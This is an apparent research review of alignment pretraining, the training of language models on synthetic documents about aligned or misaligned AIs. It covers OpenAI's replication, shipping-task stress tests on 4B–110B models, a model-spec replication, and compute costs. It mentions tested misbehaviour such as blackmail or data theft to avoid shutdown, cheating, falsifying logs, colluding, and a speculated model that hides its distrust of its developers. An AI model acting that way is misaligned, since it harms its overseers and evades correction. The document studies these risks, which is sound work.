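OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had published. OpenAI's report gives no parameter count or compute figure. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs. A third version skipped this stage. OpenAI did not mix in replay data. It chose this stage because changes to it are easier to test than changes to pretraining, which makes companies more likely to adopt them.

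All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. Afterward, the versions did about equally well on hard science questions and competitive programming.

This is close to the test that the LessWrong reader wanted from Anthropic, since the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. On the two-choice scenarios of Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions chose the aligned answer much more often. A more capable model has less room to improve on such questions.

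OpenAI also ran seven chat tests that were less like the documents. Several were more realistic, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. On five of the seven, reading about good AIs rather than bad ones made little difference. Good examples led to less blackmail, but bad examples led to better results on a test of concern for human wellbeing. Both versions did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without the documents.

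OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behavior more readily. But the third version had no extra training, so some of the benefit may come from training on 340 million more tokens, whatever their content. A version trained on unrelated documents would have helped to settle this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh included that kind of control in a far smaller study.

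The three versions were indistinguishable on average when tested as agents with chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The version with good examples behaved best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other AIs, and worst on one about checking long documents. On most of the chat tests, further reinforcement learning improved alignment more than either set of documents did.

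A researcher who had helped make the documents replied on a forum that the results were more encouraging than they looked. The team had put the dataset together in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expected better documents to do more for agents. The researcher also thought it a good sign that differences between the models survived so much reinforcement learning, including in several of the chat tests. This is fair for the two-choice questions but less convincing for the chat tests, where documents about misbehaving AIs mostly worked just as well.

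OpenAI's results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to, even though both companies used around 350 million tokens. The test they share in some form is blackmail, which good documents reduced in both studies. The documents were also quite different. Those of Tice and colleagues describe an unnamed or fictional AI choosing between two actions, while many of Anthropic's explain the values of one named assistant, which later training reinforced. Either difference could account for Anthropic's better results, and so could the lack of safety training in OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI says it would like to see documents about a model's specification tested.

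### Could a capable model tell that the documents are invented?

A forum post in June 2026 argued that this kind of training could backfire as models improve. Language models are good at guessing where a text comes from, and nothing else in the training data refers to the invented studies and stories. There is also some evidence that models learn to recognize unreliable documents and give them less weight. A capable model might work out that its developers had fabricated part of its picture of the world because they didn't trust it. It could then imitate the hero of *The Matrix*, who discovers that his world is an illusion and rebels. The author called the argument speculative and preferred openly stated principles, such as Claude's constitution, to invented evidence.

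One reader replied that no experiment supports the idea, and that a model given a good start has less reason to resent its later training than a model without one. The reader cited newer research in which the stated reliability of a source made little difference to whether a model absorbed a document's claims. The reader also suggested that developers could tell the model that the documents are synthetic and explain what they are for. The author liked this suggestion but pointed out that the same research found invented beliefs to be fragile when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. As models learn more about the world, more of the invented material might contradict what they know. That research also used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the work of Tice and colleagues.

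Another reader thought the danger was unlikely because a model would have to either understand its own situation while reading the documents, or recall them in detail much later and tell them apart from all the other synthetic text in its training. The author replied that a model might store real and invented documents differently from the start, and use that difference once it has a personality.

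Brazilek and Tidmarsh had already considered this objection in their paper. They argue that obviously synthetic text still influences models, including theirs, and that developers don't need to hide what they are doing. They add that if the technique is known to work, a model predicting the behavior of an AI trained this way should predict that the training worked. However, their own documents illustrate the forum author's concern. They present false findings as real research, and a sample news article quotes a "Dr. Sarah Chen", a name common in AI-generated text. A frontier model could detect that the documents are synthetic, though an 8-billion-parameter model may not.

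Anthropic's instructions forbid claims about real people and events and ban overused names, including "Sarah" and "Chen." The stories in its first experiment were plainly fictional and still reduced misalignment in a production-scale model, which is the best evidence so far that documents don't have to pass as real. But the tests counted acts such as blackmail and sabotage, so a model that had come to distrust its developers without showing it might pass them.

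## Stress tests of continued training on models of 12 to 110 billion parameters

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their own models on similar amounts of synthetic text and got different results, and neither published the sizes of its models. In September 2026, Baines and colleagues published tests of the same approach on open models. They point out that most earlier reproducible work used fairly small models and small amounts of text, which makes it hard to tell how the effects change with either. They therefore varied model size from 4 billion to about 110 billion parameters and the amount of text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

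### Models, training text and cost

The researchers mainly used Google's Gemma 3 12B and 27B and GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran some experiments on Gemma 3 4B. They continued pretraining the base version of each model on synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of replay data, updating all the weights. They then instruction-tuned each model on 100 million tokens of example conversations from the Olmo 3 project. This stage used about a tenth as much text as Olmo 3's own post-training and left out reasoning training and reinforcement learning. Finally, they used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 8,192 examples of a single task.

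The token counts include repetition. Each document appeared four times, so the run with 1 billion tokens used 250 million unique tokens. Replay data brought that run's total to 2 billion.

GLM-4.5-Air has 110.5 billion parameters but uses only about 12 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a set of separate blocks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N is then the number of parameters in use. The largest run took about

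6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

compared with 1.3 × 10²¹ for an ordinary model of the same size. Per token, GLM needs about as much arithmetic as Gemma 12B and less than half as much as Gemma 27B.

It doesn't save memory in the same way, because any block may be needed for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 221 gigabytes, almost the combined memory of three H100s, and full training has to store several more numbers for each parameter. The researchers kept some of these in a compressed 8-bit format for GLM only, presumably to save memory.

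The main task involved 44 models, not counting a few made by grafting. If the researchers trained each one separately, the first two stages took about 10²¹ FLOP in total, less than 5% of the compute Tice and colleagues used for one pretraining run.

### The shipping task

The researchers invented a trading region where AI clerks assign ships' crews to voyages. A clerk's motive can be either to maximize profit or to follow a charter that never mentions price. Maximizing profit means picking the cheapest crew, because the payment for each voyage is fixed. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any required specialty. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties.

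In one of the paper's examples, a voyage needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and pays 700 coins. A crew called Kest charges a fee of 40, a rate of 20 per sailor per day and a supplement of 65:

40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510, and the other three cost between 795 and 890. Kest is also the only crew with a skill of at least 4. Both motives therefore lead to Kest, so an example with that answer doesn't show which motive the clerk followed.

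If Uvara instead has a skill of 4 and has done six runs this year to Kest's seven, both crews qualify, and the charter gives the voyage to Uvara because it has had less work. A clerk maximizing profit would still choose Kest and save 105 coins. The researchers tested models on cases of this second kind, where the charter's choice cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

One version of each model trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control only on ordinary text. Both document collections followed the same plan of titles and formats, which came from a model that wasn't given either rule. This is a good precaution because the collections might otherwise have differed in style as well as content.

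### Documents as a tiebreaker

In the first experiment, all 8,192 fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, like the original case of Kest. This table shows how often the models then followed the charter when the motives conflicted. The first figure in each cell is for the model trained on charter documents, and the second is for its control.

| Tokens of charter documents | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
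|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% / 12% | 18% / 21% | not run | not run |
| 5 million | 11% / 10% | 39% / 29% | 48% / 40% | not run |
| about 19 million | not run | 49% / 18% | 46% / 32% | 84% / 53% |
| 50 million | 12% / 9% | 65% / 22% | 62% / 26% | not run |
| 190 million | not run | not run | 75% / 43% | 90% / 37% |
| 1 billion | not run | not run | not run | 89% / no control |

With enough text, the documents had a large effect on every model except the smallest. The profit documents worked too, and the GLM trained on them chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

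The results vary a lot by chance. Arcadia Impact's *scimt-dispatch-final-v1*, the notes released with one set of 12-billion-parameter models, reports that earlier runs in the project had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 13 points. Gemma 27B's four controls suggest similar variation. They differed only in how much ordinary text they had seen, yet they followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time.

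Given this much variation, the table shows no clear increase in the effect with model size beyond 12 billion parameters. At about 19 million tokens, the documents added 31 points for Gemma 12B, 14 for Gemma 27B and 31 for GLM, whose run used a slightly different recipe. At 50 million tokens, they added 43 points for Gemma 12B and 36 for Gemma 27B. GLM's 90% is the highest score in the table among runs with a matched control, but GLM's controls also followed the charter fairly often.

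### Overriding the documents with 164 examples

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflict and the answer is the cheapest crew. GLM's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. With five times as much document text, 1 billion tokens, it fell from 89% to 17%, so the additional text gave little extra protection. With the largest amount of document text tested for each model, Gemma 12B fell to 9% and Gemma 27B to 5%, about the same as their controls. These drops are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

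The override is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well. Only the 164 examples in that 2% distinguished between the motives, and all of them favored profit, so learning to maximize profit was a reasonable response to the fine-tuning data.

Another experiment used a mixture in which 10% of the examples favored the charter, 10% favored profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the documents' effect disappeared here too. This test is less fair than the equal split suggests, because fine-tuning trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples. Here that means choosing each way about half the time, whatever the documents taught.

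In the opposite direction, the documents' effect persisted better in one case. When 2% of the examples favored the charter, the GLM trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for its control. This was the only clear resistance the researchers found. They ran the 1-billion-token dose only with charter documents, so they couldn't check whether more profit documents would have strengthened the resistance.

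These results suggest that training on documents can influence behavior that later training doesn't determine, but usually can't override behavior that it demonstrates. That would be a serious weakness for a company, because post-training datasets are large and messy, and some of the data probably rewards behavior the developer doesn't want.

The override also didn't show up in conversation. Baines and colleagues questioned two GLM models trained on charter documents, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other on a mix that included the 2% favoring profit. The two showed equal knowledge of the charter, recited it about as often and expressed a similar preference for rules over profit, so the difference between them appeared only in the shipping task.

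The researchers compare this with an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. That version cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. In both cases, someone who tested the model only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

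Telling Gemma 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, also did little to change its choices. It followed the charter significantly more only when the prompt contained the full rules.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate every behavior they want, and documents are appealing partly because they might fill the gaps. To test this, the researchers used fine-tuning examples in which two of the charter's seven rules never decided the answer, though the documents covered both. One rule was the weekly limit on runs, and the other was a tiebreaker in favor of crews with more deferrals that quarter. This time, all the examples favored the charter.

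The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On the other two rules, GLM, which was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for its control. Gemma 27B did so 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control. If chance variation is as large here as on the main test, GLM's gain is probably real, but Gemma's could easily be luck.

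Some of that gain came from demonstrations in the documents. About half of the documents worked through a specific case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions, both models gained less. In a related test with Gemma 12B and ambiguous fine-tuning, removing the worked cases for every rule lowered charter-following from 65% to 37%, not far above the control's 22%. The documents may therefore work partly as extra task examples in another format, which would make them less useful for teaching behavior that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

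A second invented setting gave similar results. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4," a fictional version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules and omitted four others, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. Before fine-tuning, the GLM trained on the most text followed the omitted rules 75% of the time on targeted questions. After 1,024 fine-tuning examples, this fell to 50%, although none of the examples contradicted those rules.

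This experiment also varied model size and the amount of text separately, which few studies in this area have done. After training on 40 million tokens of Python 4 documents and the same fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the missing rules 8% of the time, the 31-billion-parameter model 26% and GLM 11%. With about 200 million tokens, GLM reached 50%, so more text helped it much more than its extra parameters did. However, each figure comes from a single run, and GLM's result at 40 million tokens may be close to the 12-billion-parameter model's because only 12 billion of GLM's parameters are active.

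The researchers were initially misled because the models got better at programming problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the models had nearly always solved the problems without using those rules.

### Weaker effects under reinforcement learning

The experiments so far used supervised examples. For reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a model that could reason reliably, so they grafted the effect of the documents onto the public assistant version of Gemma 4 26B, another mixture-of-experts model. After supervised training on ambiguous cases, the version with charter documents followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control, according to the full results. (The main text describes the gain as 34%.)

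Reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without written reasoning, reduced the gap to 8 points, and both versions mostly chose profit. When the models could reason before answering, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage at the start, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of training. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting its phrases, but then picked the cheapest one. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had failed to recall some rules or had recalled them without applying them.

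The paper doesn't explain why reinforcement learning weakens the effect. One possible explanation draws on *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a forum post that doesn't discuss the study but argues that reward strengthens whichever motive leads to high-scoring behavior, which depends partly on how skilled the model is at each behavior. Adding up a few prices may be easier than applying seven rules in order. If a model makes fewer mistakes when it looks for the cheapest crew, that approach earns more reward, even though both approaches give the same answers when carried out correctly. Supervised training has less of this bias because it supplies the answers. This explanation is speculative, but it would be easy to test by comparing the models' error rates under each motive.

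The weaker effect is consistent with OpenAI's results, which showed mostly small differences after reinforcement learning. Anthropic found more lasting benefits in a test that used only harmlessness training.

### Repeating the model specification experiment

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). In the original demonstration, two models received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese. Before this fine-tuning, one model was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the models expressed different values on unrelated subjects.

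If documents really shape what a model learns from later examples, they should have a larger effect when the examples follow. Let T be how strongly a model expresses the value. The test is whether

[T(documents and examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

is greater than zero. Without this comparison, a model might seem to have learned patriotism from cheese when it had really just absorbed it from the documents. Across six open models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five couldn't be distinguished from zero. The method works in some models, but these results give no way to predict which.

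The original study's main safety test measured whether agents would blackmail someone or steal data to avoid being shut down. Baines and colleagues reproduced the benefit the study found, then added examples that violated the specification to the fine-tuning data. For Qwen2.5 32B, the misalignment rate was 6% with none of these examples, 31% when they made up 2% of the data, and 67% when they made up 20%, which was as high as before any of this training. Without documents, the rate was 65% when the examples made up only 2% of the data.

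The documents therefore gave considerable protection at 2%, unlike in the shipping task. A likely reason is that the other 98% of the examples demonstrated the specification, whereas the other examples in the shipping task did not indicate the right motive. Even so, a few bad examples raised misalignment fivefold.

The original study reported more robustness than this. Its chart for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50% misalignment with no bad examples, but the paper's main result for that condition is 5%, and the released model scored about 3% when Baines and colleagues tested it. A model that starts near its original level of misalignment has little room to get worse, so the chart made the method look more robust than it was. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Li and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested their method against reinforcement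 learning.

### No effect at 4 billion parameters

Gemma 3 4B followed the charter 9% to 12% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, whether it had been trained on charter documents, profit documents or neither. It was trained on up to 50 million tokens of these documents, more than twice the amount that produced a 31-point gain in the 12-billion-parameter model. A team that tested only the 4-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that the method doesn't work.

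Difficulty alone doesn't explain this result. When all the fine-tuning examples favored the charter, the small model followed it about 95% of the time, so it could learn to apply the rules it had seen demonstrated. But it didn't use the documents to choose between two explanations of the same examples. It chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time regardless of the documents, perhaps because comparing prices was much easier than applying the charter.

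The charter documents may have had some effect. When 2% of the examples favored the charter, the model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. If runs vary by 9 points, this 15-point difference is a little more than one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

The model size needed probably depends on the task, the base model and how researchers bring out the effect, and these results don't establish 4 billion parameters as a general minimum. Minder and colleagues found large effects at 3 billion, though they added text throughout pretraining and used post-training designed to match it. The grafted Gemma 4 model responded to the documents while using only about 4 billion parameters per token, but it has 26 billion in total and comes from a newer generation.

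A negative result from a small model is hard to interpret unless the same setup has worked on a larger one. Positive results are more informative, but they can also mislead. The override appeared only because the researchers added conflicting examples, which most earlier studies hadn't done at any model size. On an easier test without those examples, a larger model would have seemed to succeed.

### Limits

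The shipping task is artificial, so its charter did not appear in any model's earlier training data, and the researchers knew where a model's knowledge of the rules came from. The main weakness is that a tiebreaker based on quarterly deferrals is not much like honesty or concern for human life, which appear throughout ordinary training text. Documents about those values might build on more of the earlier training and generalize better. The charter also had to compete with profit, which was already a familiar idea.

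Because the researchers started from released models, they can't tell how much of the difference between Gemma and GLM comes from size and how much from earlier training. They also can't test whether the effect of the same documents would hold up better against conflicting examples if the model had read them from the start, as work by Minder and colleagues suggests it might.

Post-training was short, and a fuller version could either strengthen the intended behavior or erase more of the documents' effect. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that most results come from one run and that AI companies may have better methods than those they could copy from public sources. They think documents help when post-training already demonstrates everything the developer wants, but that public evidence doesn't show documents can make up for gaps or mistakes in post-training.

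### Reception

The paper had no public reviews in early December 2026, and the teams whose methods it tested don't seem to have replied to it directly in public. David Africa worked on both this paper and the study by Tice and colleagues, so the criticism doesn't come entirely from outsiders.

Baines and colleagues cite a related 2026 study by O'Brien, Africa and others in which documents shaped what models learned from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the results were sensitive to the training setup. Puria, apparently Puria Radmard, another co-author of the study by Tice and colleagues, wrote in late November that researchers should be humble about predicting how interventions will affect a model's motivations.

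## Compute, reasons and reviewers' responses compared

The table lists each study's training compute, estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND. Token counts include midtraining and replay data where the studies report them.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Regime | Main variants | FLOP per run | Stated reason for the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | 3.32 billion | From scratch | 6 on each of 3 tasks | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | Compute-optimal amount of text for this size |
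| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | About 20 per parameter | From scratch | Several at each of 6 sizes | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ to 3.9 × 10²⁰ | Larger models cost too much |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | From scratch | 8 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | Comparability with SmolLM2 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | From scratch | 8 | 2.3 × 10²² | Enough knowledge to score 50% on a test |
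| Tice and colleagues, full runs | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | From scratch | 4 | 2.3 × 10²² | More versions of the data |
| Tice and colleagues, late runs | 6.9 billion | 1 billion | Continued pretraining | 3 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | Quick to repeat, and usable on existing models |
| Minder and colleagues, smaller | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | From scratch | 5 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | None |
| Minder and colleagues, larger | 3 billion | 500 billion | From scratch | 5 | 9.0 × 10²¹ | None |
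| Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 110.5 billion, 12 billion active | Up to 2 billion | Continued pretraining | 44 across 4 models | Up to 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Earlier reproducible work was small |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | 5.12 million | Continued pretraining with LoRA | 2 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Full pretraining was harder to test |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | 340 million | Continued pretraining | 3 | Unknown | Changes at this stage are easier to test |
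| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed | Up to 350 million | Continued pretraining | Several | Unknown | None |

### What the runs cost

The formula alone doesn't account for the 20,000 H100-hours that Tice and colleagues report for each full run. Their chips averaged 449 trillion operations per second, so 2.3 × 10²² FLOP should have taken about 14,100 hours. However, O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token for the same architecture, instead of 6. That brings the total to 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, and the time to

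3.14 × 10²² / (449 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 19,400 hours

This agrees well with the reported figure, assuming both teams used the same memory-saving technique.

Dividing reported chip-hours by 6ND is simpler for planning, because the result already includes such overheads. The 1.7-, 3- and 6.9-billion-parameter runs with known times took about 690 to 880 H100-hours per 10²¹ FLOP. Different teams ran them with different software and on clusters of 32 to 256 chips, so the range should be a reasonable guide for new experiments of this size.

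The price of an H100-hour varies much more. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in rental prices, which it links to growing demand for Claude and open models and to new funding for AI companies. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, cites SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year contracts, which rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. A 20,000-hour run costs $47,000 at the March price. At the October price, it would have cost $34,000, close to the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues estimated.

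A team that needs chips for only a week may pay far more than the one-year price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of time at $5.97 per H100-hour. The next table uses both prices and treats a GH200 as an H100.

| One run | H100-hours | At $2.35 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | About 2 | $5 | $12 |
| Tice and colleagues, continued pretraining | About 36 | $85 | $215 |
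| Minder and colleagues, smaller | 790 | $1,900 | $4,700 |
| *Safety Pretraining* | About 5,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Minder and colleagues, larger | 6,300 | $15,000 | $38,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 15,632 | $37,000 | $93,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, full run | About 20,000 | $47,000 | $119,000 |

These figures exclude data preparation, which takes very different amounts of compute depending on the model used. Minder and colleagues scored 1.15 trillion tokens for harm with a small classifier in 579 chip-hours. Writing reflections took far more compute, and they compared about ten models before choosing one. Their estimates for 102 million documents ranged from 10,800 chip-hours with gpt-oss-120b to 1.7 million with Kimi K2.5. They eventually annotated half that many documents, but even that would have taken about 37 times as many chip-hours with Kimi as all the pretraining at the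 larger scale.

### Reasons the researchers give, and reasons to infer

Researchers have to choose a model size, an amount of text and a number of runs, and a reason for one choice often doesn't explain the others. Korbak and colleagues used the compute-optimal ratio to choose their amount of text, but not their model size. O'Brien and colleagues used the 50% test score only to decide when to stop training.

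Tice and colleagues come closest to explaining their model size, saying they chose to train more models rather than more capable ones. Four of their full runs use about as much compute as training one 13.8-billion-parameter model at the same 80 tokens per parameter. That model might have handled harder tests, but the study would have had no control to compare it with.

*Safety Pretraining* cites comparability with existing models as its reason. This probably influenced Minder and colleagues too, since they copied the SmolLM2 architecture for their smaller model and based the larger one on Llama 3.2, but they say only that their overall setup followed established choices. They also prepared data for a run of 1 trillion tokens but used only the first half. They don't explain why, though a shortage of chip time is an obvious possibility.

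The studies chose their training regimes mostly to stay close to deployed models. OpenAI and Geodesic preferred late stages of training partly because companies could more easily adopt changes made there. Baines and colleagues gave the small scale of earlier reproducible work as their motive.

Two likely reasons are inferences from facts in the papers. Tice and colleagues say their baseline came from the Deep Ignorance checkpoint, but they don't say the checkpoint determined their model size. It probably did, because the checkpoint would have been useless as a control for models of any other size.

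The other is access to donated or publicly funded hardware. Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing and other supporters for their compute. Minder and colleagues had a grant of time on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. Neither paper says that the available hours determined its model sizes. But a team with free compute may have little money for anything else, so the rental prices above may not reflect its options.

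Tice and colleagues also give cost as their reason for not repeating runs, as do Baines and colleagues. The reason is more convincing for Tice and colleagues, since another seed would have meant another full run at around $47,000. By the rates above, the document stage of Baines and colleagues' largest GLM run would take about 100 to 125 H100-hours, or roughly $300 at the lower price. The real cost was surely higher, because mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently and every repeat also needs instruction tuning. Still, a few repeats of the most important comparisons seem affordable. Baines and colleagues did repeat the final fine-tuning stage with several seeds, but this measures only the variation that this stage adds.

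### Why the timing results disagree

Tice and colleagues found that late insertion worked nearly as well as insertion throughout training, but Minder and colleagues found that it did much worse on tests of values. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues, larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Documents about AIs that choose well | First-person reflections on ordinary documents |
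| Amount, early and late | 5.5 billion and 0.5 billion tokens | The same 2.7 billion tokens |
| Late stage | A short extra run after midtraining | The final decay of the learning rate |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
| Test | Scenarios that the documents retell | Untargeted dilemmas and constitution questions |
| Post-training | About 4 billion tokens of general conversations, then preference pairs | 145 million tokens in the style of the reflections |
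| Late version compared with early | 15.2% and 13.2% misaligned | 19 points more risky choices in dilemmas |

Several of these differences make the disagreement harder to explain. The late models of Tice and colleagues had a tenth as much synthetic text as the early ones, which should have put them at a disadvantage. They also went through about 28 times as much supervised post-training as the models of Minder and colleagues, so if post-training weakens what a model learned most recently, it should have weakened theirs more. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Minder and colleagues found that the early version's lead grew with the training budget, yet Tice and colleagues had the larger budget and found that early insertion barely mattered.

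The two studies conflict partly because "late" means different things in each. Tice and colleagues got their good result from continued pretraining on a high concentration of synthetic documents. Their midtraining-only version did noticeably worse after post-training, so adding text only in midtraining fell short in both studies.

Post-training probably explains more. The early version's advantage on the dilemmas depended mostly on post-training that matched the reflections. Tice and colleagues post-trained only on general data, so their models may have had an early advantage that post-training never brought out.

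This can't explain why late documents worked so well for them. A better explanation is the close match between their documents and test questions.

Minder and colleagues have other evidence that timing matters more for some behaviors than others. They varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, and the versions with early reflections kept their lead on values throughout. They also tried to disrupt the finished models, either by changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn or by removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Both methods broke every version's refusals, but the versions with early reflections stayed ahead on values. A study that measures only refusals could therefore miss a benefit of starting early.

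Part of this disagreement could be tested without training new models. Both teams released their models, so someone could give the dilemmas to Tice and colleagues' early and late models. If the late models did much worse, the similarity between documents and test questions would probably explain the original result. If they did equally well, the type of text or the concentration would become more plausible explanations. Either result would still come from single training runs.

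### Whether small-scale results carry over

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how easily further training undoes alignment. They use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining. When they further fine-tuned released models of several types and sizes, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the model approached its earlier behavior. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

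Their explanation treats a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Suppose the model has to compress a large pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and an even smaller set of new examples D₃. As D₃ grows, the model fits both earlier sets less well, but at different rates:

(rate of loss on D₂) / (rate of loss on D₁) ~ |D₁| / |D₂|

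The symbol ~ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion and 4 billion tokens, a ratio of about 140, so the fit to the post-training data would deteriorate roughly 140 times as fast. This calculation is only illustrative, because the constant is unknown and the theorem assumes, among other things, that the data sets are independent of each other.

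Tice and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the effects of pretraining grow with model size and data, though they say it is unknown how safety interventions themselves scale. That caution is justified because synthetic documents make up only about 1% of the pretraining data. If these documents behave like the rest of that data, their effects should be hard to remove, but if they behave like a small separate data set, their effects could be nearly as fragile as those of post-training.

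The formula also includes the sizes of the data sets but not their order. It could therefore explain why the effects of 5.5 billion synthetic tokens lasted better than those of 500 million, but not why Minder and colleagues' early and late versions differed, since both learned from the same reflections.

More direct evidence on filtering out knowledge is fairly encouraging. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier work by Lee and colleagues found that models of up to 500 million parameters resisted up to 500 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material. Deep Ignorance reached a similar conclusion with models about 14 times as large and fine-tuning attacks 20 times as long. Rathi and Radford's results across six model sizes are mostly consistent with this, except that filtering became relatively easier to undo in larger models.

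Small experiments on values and behavior have misled in both directions. Minder and colleagues conclude from results such as those on the dilemmas that small experiments may underestimate the benefits. Baines and colleagues' unresponsive 4-billion-parameter model is another example.

Results from less capable models may also overstate the effect of alignment pretraining. The main evidence is OpenAI's experiment, in which Tice and colleagues' documents made less difference to a more capable model. OpenAI also used different post-training, so capability alone may not explain the smaller effect.

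### What readers asked for

No peer reviews are accessible, so the best record of outside criticism is in forum comments. The commenters chose to take part and mostly already cared about AI safety, so they are a poor substitute for assigned reviewers.

Reviewers' most common concern was whether the results would hold in more capable models. It came up in discussions of work by Korbak et al., O'Brien et al., Tice et al., Kutasov et al. and Minder et al. Only the discussion of Korbak et al. included a direct request for the same experiment on larger models. In the others, reviewers argued that a capable model might infer knowledge filtered out of its training data, pursue power regardless of what it had read, or learn bad habits from a weaker model's writing. Using a somewhat larger model wouldn't necessarily resolve these objections, because testing them requires models that can reason and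 act over long tasks.

Readers also asked for better comparisons, and those requests changed the papers more. Tice and colleagues added a model that several people wanted, and Minder and colleagues added harder attacks. Both additions were possible at the existing model sizes. The researchers' own lists of future work emphasize scale more, with O'Brien and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues all calling for larger models or measurements of how the effects change with size.

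Acceptance has no obvious relationship with model scale. ICML selected the 124-million-parameter study for a talk in 2023, NeurIPS accepted the 1.7-billion-parameter study in 2025, and conferences accepted both 6.9-billion-parameter studies in 2026. These four decisions can't show whether reviewers cared about model size. They come from three conferences over several years, during which the models that academic teams could afford to train also grew. There are also no known rejections to compare them with.
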